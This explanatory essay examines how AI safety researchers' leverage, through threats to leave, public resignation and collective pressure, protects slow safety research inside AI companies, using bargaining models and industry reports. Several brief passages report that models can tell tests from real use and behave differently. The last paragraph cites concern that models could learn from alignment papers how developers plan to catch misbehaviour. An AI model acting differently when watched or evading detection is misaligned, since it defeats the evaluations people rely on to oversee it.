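# How researchers' bargaining power and reputation protect safety research inside AI companies

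## Why slow safety research needs protection, and what protection can be informal

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable AI models and also employ researchers who study how to make those models safe. Both kinds of work draw on the same payroll and specialised chips. Some safety work directly serves current products, such as building the filters that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions. Other safety work concerns systems that do not exist yet, and it may take years to produce a usable result. Where no law or contract requires managers to fund this slower work, it continues only because they choose to fund it. They may do so partly because the researchers could leave, or could damage the company's reputation by speaking against it.

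Long-horizon safety research is work on making AI systems safe that will take years to produce results and doesn't help any current product. Capabilities research is work that makes models more powerful or useful rather than safer.

One example of long-horizon safety research is the study of how people can supervise models more capable than themselves. People can check a model's answers by reading them only until the model is so much better than they are that they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. In December 2023 a team at OpenAI published experiments on a small version of this problem, in which, as Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one. The weaker model stands in for the human supervisor and the stronger one for a future system. It takes years to find out whether a method that works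 between two present-day models will also work between people and a far more capable machine.

Interpretability is another example. A neural network, the kind of program behind these models, consists of billions of numbers set by an automatic training process, and an engineer learns almost nothing by reading them. Researchers try to work out what computation the numbers carry out. Some findings already help engineers debug models. The more distant aim is to inspect a model for intentions its makers did not want it to have, without having to trust its answers.

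### Why the work loses in an ordinary budget

A manager dividing a budget considers what each project will bring the company, how soon, and how surely, so delay counts against safety research from the start. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, economic theory suggests that firms may systematically underinvest in reducing risk when an action's consequences come long afterward. They would have to pay now for a later, uncertain benefit.

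The benefit of safety research is also hard to measure. A product team can point to new users, revenue or a score on a standard test, but safety research succeeds partly by preventing accidents. Even testing a finished model has become less reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities before release. If researchers struggle to establish how safe this year's model is, they can hardly show the people who set budgets how much safer their project will make a model several generations away.

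A published method for supervising stronger models is as useful to a competitor as to the company that paid for it. If the method prevents a disaster, people who never bought anything from either company also benefit. Economists call such benefits spillovers. Exploratory safety research also has large fixed costs that come before anyone knows whether the idea works. Spillovers and upfront costs are the usual argument for public research grants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance as a way of regulating AI developers, cites both as reasons to strongly suspect that too little of this research is done.

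These handicaps multiply, as an invented example shows. Suppose a safety project, if it succeeds, would be worth $100 million to the whole industry in five years. A company that requires a return of 20% a year values that sum today at about $40 million (100 divided by 1.2 five times). If the company can keep only a quarter of the benefit, the value falls to $10 million, and if the project has an even chance of failing, to $5 million. The company will therefore choose a product improvement that costs the same and brings in $6 million this year, although by the same calculation the safety project is worth $20 million to the industry.

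We know less about how strongly these pressures act on real AI companies than the reasoning suggests. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* based its concern on economic principles and studies of other fields because direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) has since modelled that market using game theory, with one company providing a language model and several competing firms building products on it. In this model, the provider may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full benefit of its spending. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, so competition does not always leave safety underfunded. But Tsoy's examples of harm are toxicity, malicious use and misinformation, which customers can encounter in current products. Research on future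 systems does not address problems that customers already encounter, so the provider's weak incentive probably matters more there.

Company leaders have also questioned whether to favour slow research done apart from products. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote in May 2024 that safety needs "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn reads this as putting models under development ahead of theory about later ones. If Altman and Brockman are right, some of the projects that lose out in the budget deserve to. The case for slow research depends on there being failures that appear only in more capable models, and that researchers could not fix in time if they began work on a remedy only when the first such model arrived.

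### How a company hands out people, compute and time

Research teams inside a company compete most openly for compute, the processing power of specialised chips. In taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that every team at OpenAI has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they get, and that the company's most intense internal conversations are about how to divide it.

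AI companies usually set compute budgets periodically and consider extra requests in between. At OpenAI in 2024, according to Kahn, managers reassessed the compute budget every quarter. A team that wanted to start something new between budget meetings could ask senior managers for "flex" compute, meaning chip capacity beyond its budget. By late 2025, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were also reviewing and ranking about 300 projects every one to two months, Chen said in Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). He said that the division of compute showed the research staff of about 500 what the priorities were, and that people were very creative in trying to arrange backroom deals for chips.

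The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits", as they do at other large technology companies. People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models were often refused compute or given too little to test their ideas. Chen disputed this and said that long-term, foundational research still took the majority of the company's compute.

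Neither account shows how safety research fares. The complaints concerned work outside language models, such as image and video generation. Chen's long-term research included a plan to build an automated researcher, which is largely a capabilities goal. A company can devote most of its chips to long-term goals and still devote very few to long-term safety research.

A project gets its people through hiring approvals and team assignments. Assignments matter more than outsiders may think, because a manager can end a line of research by moving its members to other work, without firing anyone.

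Time is the hardest of these resources to see because no one budgets it separately. A project has time as long as reviewers let it continue without results and managers don't move its staff to an emergency. Such emergencies do happen. The Irish Times reported that in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, after Google released a model that outperformed OpenAI's on independent tests.

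Frequent reviews threaten slow projects even when each review is likely to go well. A three-year project passes through twelve quarterly budgets. If it had a 95% chance of surviving each one, independently of the others, its chance of reaching the end would be 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54%. With the same chance per review, it would be 40% if reviews came every two months and 16% if they came monthly. Real reviews are not independent, and a project that has survived several may be safer in the next, but it still has to pass more of them than a product feature that ships in three months and is reviewed once.

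### Formal mechanisms and informal protection

A formal mechanism is a written, enforceable arrangement that secures resources for the research, such as a contract, a reserved budget or a law. Informal protection has no enforceable rule behind it, and the resources stay safe because the company's leaders fear losing staff or reputation, or because custom favours the work. A published promise that nobody can enforce, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute to research on controlling superhuman AI, is therefore informal protection.

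Much of what AI companies do about safety is voluntary in this sense. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, and a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of these practices legal requirements. But even a binding rule about managing a model's risks does not necessarily reserve any money or chips for research that will take years to produce results.

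Informal protection works through four channels:

- The private threat to leave. A researcher lets executives know that a refusal of compute or staff will end in a departure. Outsiders need never hear of it.
- The public resignation. A researcher goes and explains why, at some cost to the company's standing with recruits, customers or governments.
- Collective pressure by staff. Employees sign letters, petition or stop work together, so that managers cannot solve the problem by replacing one person.
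- Reputation and shared norms. Executives keep funding the work because it attracts staff and credit, or because people in the company have come to regard it as a normal part of what they do, without anyone having to object first.

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the usual terms for such pressures in a 1970 book. People who see an organisation getting worse can leave it (exit) or speak up to change it (voice). Loyalty makes exit harder, which gives people a reason to try voice first. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay that returns to the book's argument, Hirschman (1980) added that voice conveys detailed information, while silent exit conveys almost none. He thought voice was especially valuable when a demand has arisen before anyone knows how to satisfy it, and especially likely when the public interest is at stake. For example, customers quietly stop buying a food that tastes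 worse, but they complain about a health hazard. Both conditions hold for AI safety. A researcher who leaves silently gives managers little idea of what was wrong. One who resigns publicly combines exit with voice, and one who threatens to resign uses the possibility of exit to get a hearing.

A chance to be heard is more useful to people with bargaining power. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) takes this term from labour economics, where it means the ability to make a failure to agree harmful to the other side while avoiding or withstanding the harm oneself. Belfield judged AI workers' bargaining power to be strong because their employers depend on highly skilled people, struggle to replace them and cannot carry on with a skeleton crew. But Belfield also noted that technology companies lack unions and commonly use non-disclosure agreements, which restrict what employees can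 say in public even after they leave.

### What the company loses when a researcher leaves

Belfield treats AI workers as a single community that includes company researchers, academics and campaigners. But the effect of a threat to leave on research budgets depends a good deal on which kind of researcher makes it.

Losing a capabilities researcher may delay or weaken a company's next model and may improve a competitor's, so companies bid for these researchers. Chen told Core Memory that Meta had approached half of Chen's direct reports before it hired anyone from OpenAI, and that all of them had declined. Chen thought Meta had about $10 billion a year to spend on talent. OpenAI did not match Meta's offers dollar for dollar or try to keep everyone. Chen said the aim was to know who the key people were and keep them.

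When a long-horizon safety researcher leaves, the departure delays no products, only results that were already years away. If the researcher continues the work at a rival and publishes it, the old employer can read the paper, and in the meantime it can use the chips for something else. The features that make this research hard to defend in a budget meeting therefore also weaken its researchers' threat to leave. The company mostly stands to lose credibility when it tells governments and customers that it takes the risks seriously, and the goodwill of the colleagues who stay.

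The high pay that Belfield took as a sign of bargaining power does not show how much less bargaining power safety researchers have than capabilities researchers. In 2018, AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year, but that figure covers the whole field and probably reflects, in large part, demand for people who can improve products. Unless rival companies also compete to hire people for safety work, safety researchers benefit fully from that demand only if they are willing to do capabilities work.

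Many people could do either safety or capabilities research, and some methods serve both. Researchers concerned with safety did much to develop the technique of training a model on human judgements of its answers, which also made chatbots far more useful to customers. Someone with these skills can bargain as a capabilities researcher and ask for safety resources in return. So can a colleague who has never worked on safety but would leave a company that gave it up.

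## How the prospect of leaving turns into research resources

Suppose a safety team asks its employer for more chips and mentions that a competitor has offered some. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict what two bargainers like these will agree on. Before Nash, economists tended to explain the outcome by a vague "bargaining ability", as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989). Nash assumed that both parties were rational and equally skilled, so the outcome depended on what each would gain from a deal compared with having none.

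### Dividing the gain from a deal

Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes (u₁ − q₁)(u₂ − q₂), where u₁ and u₂ are what the two parties get from the deal, and q₁ and q₂ are what they get if they fail to agree. If one party can pass value to the other dollar for dollar, both gain equally from this deal.

In an invented example, a safety team's departure would cost its company $90 million a year, and a rival has offered the team compute worth $30 million a year. If the company provides compute worth $x million a year, it ends up $(90 − x) million better off than if the team left, and the team ends up $(x − 30) million better off than at the rival. The product (90 − x)(x − 30) is largest when x is 60, so the team gets compute worth $60 million a year, and each side is $30 million a year better off than without a deal.

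The company can weaken the team's position by preparing to do without it. It might hire replacements, rely on research that others publish, or hand some of the work to AI systems. If this halves the loss from the team's departure to $45 million, the even split gives the team $37.5 million. If the loss falls below $30 million, no deal is possible and the team leaves, because the rival offers more than the team is worth to the company.

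In general, the team gets the average of the company's loss and the rival's offer. If the rival raises its offer by $10 million, the team gets $5 million more even if it stays.

Binmore and colleagues note that economists commonly model wage negotiations this way but argue that the method often gives outside options too much weight. An outside option is what a party gets if it abandons the talks. In their model, the two sides take turns making offers, and either can walk away after refusing one. Suppose the team stops work during the dispute, so the company gets none of the $90 million and the team gets no compute. If both are equally impatient to settle, they split the $90 million evenly and the team gets $45 million. The rival's $30 million makes no difference, because the team would do worse by taking it. The rival's offer matters only when the even split is worth less than $30 million,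 and then the company only has to match it.

| Yearly loss if the team leaves | Each side gains equally over the rival's offer | The rival's offer is only an exit |
|---|---|---|
| $90 million | $60 million | $45 million |
| $45 million | $37.5 million | $30 million |
| $25 million | Team leaves | Team leaves |

The middle column is the better guide when both sides settle mainly because they fear the talks could collapse at any moment and the team would join the rival, and the right-hand column is better when they settle because delay itself hurts them.

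If the researchers keep working normally while they wait for an answer, the company loses nothing by delaying, and it need only match the rival's $30 million to keep them. Even a stoppage would put little immediate pressure on executives if the results were not due for five years. A less patient party also gets a smaller share. In Binmore and colleagues' model, a party that discounts the future at twice the other's rate gets a third of the total instead of half.

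Executives may still prefer to answer a rival's offer with salary or shares rather than compute, especially when chips are short and every chip they give the team comes from someone else's project. If each dollar's worth of compute costs the company $1.25 in lost product revenue, Nash's solution in the first example falls from $60 million of compute to $51 million. Researchers who want resources for their work have to ask for them, and may have to turn down money to get them.

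### When the company keeps an informal promise

The company cannot hand over several years of compute on the day it agrees to a deal. It promises the compute, and next year's executives decide whether to deliver it. Economists call this kind of agreement a relational contract, which Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) define in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* as an informal agreement sustained by the value of future relationships. They point out that even formal-looking procedures, such as capital budgeting, often make no sense without the informal agreements around them.

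A formal contract has to state its terms in advance, and a court must be able to check afterwards whether they were met. Research rarely allows this, since nobody knows at the start how many chips a promising result will require. An informal promise can depend on things that only insiders can judge. But because no court will enforce it, the promise has to be self-enforcing, meaning that whoever makes it would lose more later by breaking it than they would gain now.

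Let B be what the team's cooperation is worth to the company each year, and c the yearly cost of the resources it promised. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much next year counts compared with this one. A company that keeps its promise gains B − c every year. A company that breaks it gains the whole of B this year, because it has the team's work without paying for it, and nothing from then on, because the team stops cooperating. The total value of receiving B − c every year, with later years counting for less, is (B − c)/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise therefore pays only if

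(B − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ B, which simplifies to c ≤ δB.

Baker and colleagues derive a more general version for an employer who has promised a bonus. The employer pays only if the bonus is no larger than the present value of what the relationship will later bring in beyond what the employer could earn after breaking its word.

If B is $100 million and δ is 0.9, the company will keep any promise that costs up to $90 million a year. Breaking a promise that costs $60 million a year would save $60 million now but forfeit $40 million a year from next year on, which is worth $360 million today, so the company would keep it. The company would break a promise that costs $95 million a year, because doing so saves $95 million now and forfeits only $5 million a year from next year on, which is worth $45 million today.

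In the bargaining example, the team won $60 million from a company that would have lost $90 million, so the company will keep its promise as long as δ is at least two thirds. When the company could make up half the loss, the team won $37.5 million out of $45 million, and the company will keep its promise only if δ is at least 0.83. A team that becomes easier to replace therefore gets a smaller promise, which the company has more reason to break.

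Executives may also doubt that the relationship will last. If they see a 40% chance each year that it will end for some other reason, such as a merger or a change of research direction, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.54. The company will then keep only promises that cost up to $54 million a year, so it will break the $60 million one.

The formula assumes that a team never cooperates again after a broken promise. But employees may forgive, and new ones may never hear what happened. If the team withdraws its cooperation for only one year, the limit in the same example drops from $90 million to about $47 million. The team also has to notice the breach. A canceled project is obvious, but people can dispute whether a company broke its promise if it delivers chips a few months late or counts work on product filters toward a safety budget. Baker and colleagues observe that the parties to a relational contract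 often need to understand its terms clearly.

Researchers' bargaining power also depends on who owns what they produce. Baker and colleagues compare an employee with an outside supplier who owns the equipment and therefore the product. A customer who breaks a promise to the supplier must still negotiate a price for the product, whereas an employer already owns what the employee made. AI companies own the chips, the models and usually the code, so a safety team that leaves over a broken promise can take little more than its skills and what it has published.

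### What makes the threat to leave credible

The researchers' threat has to pass a similar test. Binmore and colleagues write that the other side can dismiss a bargainer's claim that an offer is final as "mere bombast" unless carrying out the threat would be in the bargainer's interest. An executive who receives an ultimatum has to judge whether the researcher would still want to leave after hearing no.

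A firm offer from a rival strengthens a researcher's threat to leave, particularly if it specifies how much compute comes with the job. Company shares can make leaving expensive, because employees usually come to own them in stages, on a vesting schedule, and lose the rest if they leave early. If the team in the first example would lose shares that its members value as highly as $10 million of compute a year, the rival's offer is worth only $20 million to them and the even split falls from $60 million to $55 million. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the most sought-after researchers have obtained favourable vesting schedules, which should make their threats more believable.

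Many safety researchers took the job because they think their employer may build something dangerous, and they may feel most needed there when executives neglect the problem. A threat to leave is weak if the researcher would rather do underfunded safety work at a leading company than well-funded work elsewhere, and a manager who knows this can refuse the request for resources. In Hirschman's account, loyalty encourages people to speak up, but here it also lets the company ignore them.

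Still, AI workers do sometimes leave on principle. Belfield cites a small British survey from 2019 in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. The survey covers AI workers in general and does not measure effects on research budgets, but an employer could not safely assume that all threats to leave were empty.

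A researcher might try to gain credibility by announcing the ultimatum to colleagues, so that backing down would be embarrassing. Binmore and colleagues share the economist Thomas Schelling's scepticism about how often people can really bind themselves this way. They also describe a model by Vincent Crawford in which backing down carries a penalty, but neither side knows its size when making a demand. Talks can then end in deadlock, and a larger penalty does not necessarily make deadlock less likely. With an ultimatum, the researchers could therefore lose a job they wanted to keep, and the company could lose a team it would have paid for.

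The order of events also matters. When a researcher must listen to one more offer before leaving, the employer always has a last chance to match the rival. Binmore and colleagues contrast this with quick telephone deals, where a bargainer can leave as soon as the other side refuses. In that version, the theory allows for outcomes in which the other side believes the final offer and outcomes in which it doesn't. Which one occurs depends on what people expect, and they will probably base their expectations on what happened the last time someone threatened to leave.

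### Why a team is worth more than its members one by one

Suppose the team in the example has six members who understand one another's work. If one leaves, the other five cover most of the gap, and the company loses only $5 million a year. The rival offers each person compute worth $5 million. A member who negotiates alone gains nothing by staying, because the company would pay at most the $5 million the rival already offers. If all six leave together, the company loses $90 million while the rival's offers still total $30 million, and the even split again gives the team $60 million, or $10 million each.

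Binmore and colleagues discuss a case with the same weakness. A seller has one item, and two buyers each value it at a dollar. On one standard analysis, the seller gets the whole dollar because a buyer who holds out for a lower price loses the item to the other. Researchers who can replace each other are in the buyers' position. If they bargain as a unit, the company can't use one of them to replace another.

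A whole team may also attract a better offer. Its members can resume their project within weeks of arriving, whereas a researcher hired alone has to find collaborators and rebuild the tools. The company's natural response is to make generous private offers to one or two members, especially those the others depend on. The advantage of acting together disappears if losing any one of the six would make the project collapse, because each of them could then put most of the $90 million at risk by leaving alone.

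### Borrowing strength from capabilities researchers

So far the company's loss has included only the safety team's own work. The calculation changes if capabilities researchers would also leave.

Suppose losing the safety team would by itself cost the company $25 million a year, too little to justify matching the rival's $30 million. The company also employs 100 capabilities researchers, and losing any one of them would cost it $20 million. If the safety team's departure makes each of them 3 percentage points more likely to quit, the company can expect to lose three more people, at a cost of $60 million. The total expected loss is then $85 million, which is $55 million more than the rival's $30 million. If the company and the safety team split that difference evenly, the team gets $57.5 million. Almost all of the team's bargaining power comes from the risk that colleagues will quit too,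 even though those colleagues have made no demands and most of them would have stayed.

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose aims they disagreed with, because researchers were in short supply (quoted in Belfield). An OpenAI investor told Curi in 2026 that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

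But Curi's examples of researchers changing company policy concern political donations and state laws, and backing a law does not take chips from another team. Capabilities researchers compete with safety researchers for compute, so a larger safety budget may leave them with fewer chips. They may also not notice when a safety team loses some of its chips. A company that wants to reassure them can fund safety work they will see, such as testing the next model before release, while still underfunding research that is years from a result.

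The leverage also depends on colleagues continuing to care what happens to the safety team. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (August 2026), a Chinese technology report, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned staff that people were increasingly joining for the money rather than the mission. If newcomers don't care about the safety team, a company can double its capabilities staff without giving safety researchers any more protection.

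### How scarce safety researchers are

Safety researchers are few, and experienced ones are especially scarce. Roughly 600 people worldwide were estimated to work full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and the number had been growing by about a fifth a year. Fellowships that train newcomers were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the graduates are not weak candidates. But employers lack experienced staff to supervise them, and tend to hire people who can already work independently. Companies can therefore find another promising beginner readily, but have difficulty replacing an experienced researcher who can run a project.

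Training new researchers will not quickly fill the senior posts. Belfield noted in 2020 that a doctorate in machine learning takes about four years in Britain and six in the United States, and could not tell whether the supply of researchers or the demand for them would grow faster.

Demand for the most prominent AI researchers has clearly stayed ahead of supply. Brookings' *Researchers United*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, relays one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, but adds that the number had since grown. It reports packages of $5 million or more a year for standout researchers and says losing staff could be fatal to an AI company. Curi writes that after a year of bidding between companies, packages for the most elite researchers had reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

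High pay now extends well beyond the most sought-after researchers. By November 2026, Anthropic's staff were costing it an average of more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year, according to Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. None of these pay figures is specific to safety researchers, and the largest packages went to people whom rivals wanted to hire to build better models. The figures are therefore poor evidence of what a rival would pay for safety research alone.

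Rivals also recruit people who have good reason to be comfortable where they are. 新智元 reports that John Jumper, who had won a Nobel prize for work on predicting the shapes of proteins, left Google for Anthropic in June 2026 after nine years. Thinking Machines Lab, a young AI company, lost four of its co-founders within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, reportedly joined OpenAI two days after announcing the departure, to lead research on AI that improves itself. These moves show that even leading researchers will change employers, but none was an attempt to recruit a long-horizon safety team.

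The best retention figures come from the investment firm SignalFire, and they too cover employees in general. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Fortune (2025) adds that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost eleven to one.

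Anthropic kept its people even though, as TechRepublic notes, Amodei was unwilling to match the salaries Meta was offering. That fits the idea that some researchers will accept lower pay to work at a company whose aims they share. But SignalFire's researchers thought part of the flow of talent to Anthropic was predictable because it was the fashionable new company. High retention also doesn't clearly show that researchers have bargaining power. They may stay because the company gives them the resources they ask for, or because they were never willing to leave, in which case the company doesn't need to offer them anything.

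## Three views of what researchers' leverage is worth

People who agree that AI researchers are scarce disagree about what that scarcity can achieve. Some think scarce researchers are the best check on AI companies today. Others think researchers have leverage but will soon lose it, and should use it now to secure arrangements that will outlast it. Pessimists doubt that safety researchers ever had much leverage of their own, and suspect that their presence helps the companies more than it helps safety.

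### Scarce researchers as the best available check

Belfield studied campaigns by AI researchers and other technology workers between 2013 and 2019, and traced their successes to a shared culture as well as a shortage of skilled people. A shared culture can give researchers influence even when nobody threatens to leave. Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and want similar policies. An epistemic community of nuclear scientists and strategists played a key role in the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. Such experts persuade most easily when the question is new and uncertain, when they can reach decision-makers, and when they agree with one another more than their opponents do.

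Safety researchers at AI companies work on new and uncertain questions and can often talk to the executives in charge. But they have disagreed publicly about whether governments should halt the development of more powerful AI. Some want a halt, while others think it is unrealistic or would do harm.

To explain why the shortage of skilled people matters, Belfield took five economic factors from research on the relative power of unions and employers:

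- **What the company sells.** Online services need constant maintenance, so the company suffers quickly if its staff stop work. A company that sells to the public, such as Google, also has more to fear from public opinion than one with a few large clients, such as Palantir.
- **The rules of bargaining.** These favour employers, given the lack of unions and the non-disclosure agreements.
- **How the company produces.** Experts are hard to replace, though Belfield expected this to change somewhat if the work became less like research and more like routine implementation.
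- **The labour market.** High salaries showed that demand exceeded supply, although estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000.
- **Willingness to act together.** Belfield thought this was fairly strong, but wondered whether it would survive as the field grew beyond people who had spent years at the same small conferences.

In 2020 Belfield judged that every factor except the rules of bargaining favoured the workers. These factors explain the leverage of AI staff in general better than they explain the leverage of a safety team doing long-term research, whose results no customer is waiting for.

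Roy Bahat, the venture capitalist who wrote the Brookings commentary, argues that it is good for these employees to have power. He says they hear more criticism than their leaders, lose less face by changing their minds and have less reason to put the share price first. They also know which fixes might work and can act faster than a legislature. Bahat calls them society's "first line of defense and its last", and says that executives at the AI companies agree in private.

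The point about share prices has weakened as pay has risen. A researcher with shares worth many millions of dollars has much the same financial interest as an executive. Bahat acknowledges that the distinction between worker and owner is unclear at technology companies.

Bahat also counts founding new companies as a form of influence. Researchers left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and others later left to start Safe Superintelligence, in some cases because they wanted a company with different values. Bahat thinks such companies show that another approach can work and put pressure on the old employer. But Bahat invests in AI, a business that depends on people leaving to found companies, and may see the benefits more readily than the drawbacks. One drawback is that each new company adds a competitor. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic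 in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports Coxon as saying that Anthropic's staff understood the dangers better than OpenAI's but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

Researchers may have the most influence just before they join. An anonymous employee of one AI company advises people with a job offer to ask for safety measures as they would ask for more pay. They might request a properly staffed alignment team (one that works on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), a published safety plan or a board structure that lets safety come first. The employee also advises those who turn down the offer to tell the recruiter why. Recruiters have to explain to their managers why they lost a candidate, and a reason that comes up often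 enough may reach the people who set strategy. The employee had seen candidates win concessions and had heard recruiters say such requests affected the company's strategy.

The bargaining example makes this plausible. Candidates have no unvested shares to lose at the company, and many have another offer, so they can credibly threaten to go elsewhere. But the employee does not say what the candidates won or whether they still had it a year later. Once candidates join, they have more to lose by leaving if the company breaks its word. Recruits to OpenAI took a similar risk. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in 2026 that Sam Altman told early recruits the company would remain a pure nonprofit, and that programmers took large pay cuts to work there. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes their account, including OpenAI's reorganisation as a for-profit company in October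 2025.

The best historical case for researchers' leverage also comes from OpenAI. In 2017, its policy and ethics adviser, Page Hedley, suggested ways to avoid an arms race over AI, including an international body for cooperation on safety. According to Futurism, Greg Brockman was unimpressed and talked instead about playing China, Russia and other powers against one another, for example by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the goal as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party protects itself and all end up worse off. Governments would feel they had to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous if others paid.

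Executives discussed this "countries plan" with at least one potential donor, according to the New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes. They dropped it later that month, after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley said that Altman always seemed to give more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the possibility that the plan might cause a war between great powers.

According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous" and says that people had at most discussed, in general terms, how to encourage cooperation between nations. Brockman also denies having been serious. But The New Yorker says it reviewed documents from the time, and the story had circulated before. Al-Sibai reported in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher,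 had heard about such a scheme "from multiple people".

OpenAI's leaders therefore probably considered the plan seriously, but it is less certain why they abandoned it. Hedley was interpreting Altman's motives, Clark now works for Anthropic, and a plan to auction AI to rival governments could have failed for many other reasons. Even if the talk of quitting was decisive, OpenAI was then a young nonprofit that relied on people who had given up income for its mission, and a few resignations would do less damage to a company with thousands of employees.

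The staff who opposed the countries plan also only had to stop something. Belfield calls such people veto players, meaning nothing can change unless they agree. Safety researchers who want compute, by contrast, need executives to act, and to act again at each quarterly budget. A veto would be worth more if the budget were fixed for several years, because executives would then have to change it to make cuts.

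Stopping bad ideas one at a time is also exhausting. Staff protests helped end Project Maven, Google's contract with the US military. Two employees later campaigning against a censored search engine for China complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". They thought individual employees could not be the only safeguard.

Employees may also use their power for something other than safety. Bahat gives the example of OpenAI in 2023, when the board fired Altman as chief executive and a mass threat by staff to leave brought him back. According to thezvi, the board member Ilya Sutskever had assembled 70 pages of messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not run the company, and had concluded that Altman's behaviour was not conducive to creating safe AI. Whoever was right about Altman, the staff used their leverage to overturn a decision that Sutskever had supported partly on safety grounds.

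Bahat acknowledges that company leaders control the budgets and that other people, often with similar ideas, will replace those who resign. Bahat therefore proposes that employees organise. They could press for a representative on the board, or for a works council, a body through which staff formally advise executives. They could use either to influence how the company tests its models and which research gets resources. Bahat thinks employees have barely begun to use this potential, but they may have less to bargain with if they wait.

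### Leverage that researchers should use before it expires

Michael Dempsey, who posts as mhdempsey, is another investor and the managing partner of the firm Compound. In early 2026 he argued that people who care about AI safety had roughly a year left to use researchers' leverage.

Dempsey argues that while AI companies' models depend on a small number of experts, executives have to keep those experts happy. As AI does more of the work, Dempsey expects growth to depend less on experts and more on chips and the money to buy them, so executives will focus more on shareholders. A stock listing speeds this up, because it replaces a few large backers with hundreds of thousands of investors who can see the share price second by second.

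According to Dempsey, most other pressures on the companies have already failed. Safety advocates had hoped that customers, regulators and investors would reward careful developers. Instead, users rebelled against chatbots that lectured them, and the companies that moved fastest won the market. Executives can see a safety team as a source of delay that also uses scarce compute. The remaining pressure is the possibility that people will refuse to build the systems unless the company meets their conditions.

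But the threat to leave works only if the company cannot make up for the lost work in some other way. Dempsey imagines that AI can already do 40% of a junior safety researcher's job and that the share is rising quickly. The company could then use more compute to replace part of a departing team's work. Dempsey guesses that safety talent will remain scarce for only 12 to 18 months.

Dempsey also thinks safety research will be among the hardest work to automate completely. Models can detect tests and behave differently in them, so people will have to keep checking the results. If that is right, safety researchers should remain scarce for longer than other researchers. They could still lose their leverage, because an executive who mistakenly thinks an automated system is good enough will not pay to keep the team.

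Executives who doubt that they will need a team of researchers for long have less reason to keep their promises to it, so informal promises can weaken even before the researchers become replaceable. This is a strong argument for getting a written agreement early.

Dempsey, an investor, wants to make safety part of what companies sell. Business customers could require certification before they use an AI system, and contracts could set safety standards for the service. Liability for accidents that no insurer will cover could give developers another reason to prevent them. Companies would then maintain safety because it was profitable, even if they no longer needed to please researchers. This approach is less suited to long-horizon research, since customers have little reason to pay for work on systems that do not exist yet.

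Readers of the essay objected especially to its 12-month deadline. One saw no justification for that figure. Another, commenting on mhdempsey's Substack newsletter, would have bet heavily against it because people had worried about computer safety since computing began. Dempsey answered that the figure was a "barometer" and that his prediction was really based on the approach of stock listings. He thought at least one of OpenAI and Anthropic was quite likely to be public within a year. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to Nolan, and OpenAI was preparing its own. But a listing alone would not show that researchers had lost their influence.

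A different objection is that lasting arrangements can be a mistake. Rohin Shah leads Google DeepMind's safety team for artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work). In December 2025, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of training models on more alignment papers so that the models could help with alignment research. Many researchers now want to remove such papers from the training data, because a model might learn from them to act like a malicious AI, or learn how developers plan to catch it if it misbehaves. A company that had committed to the original idea would now have to break its word or do something its researchers thought was harmful.

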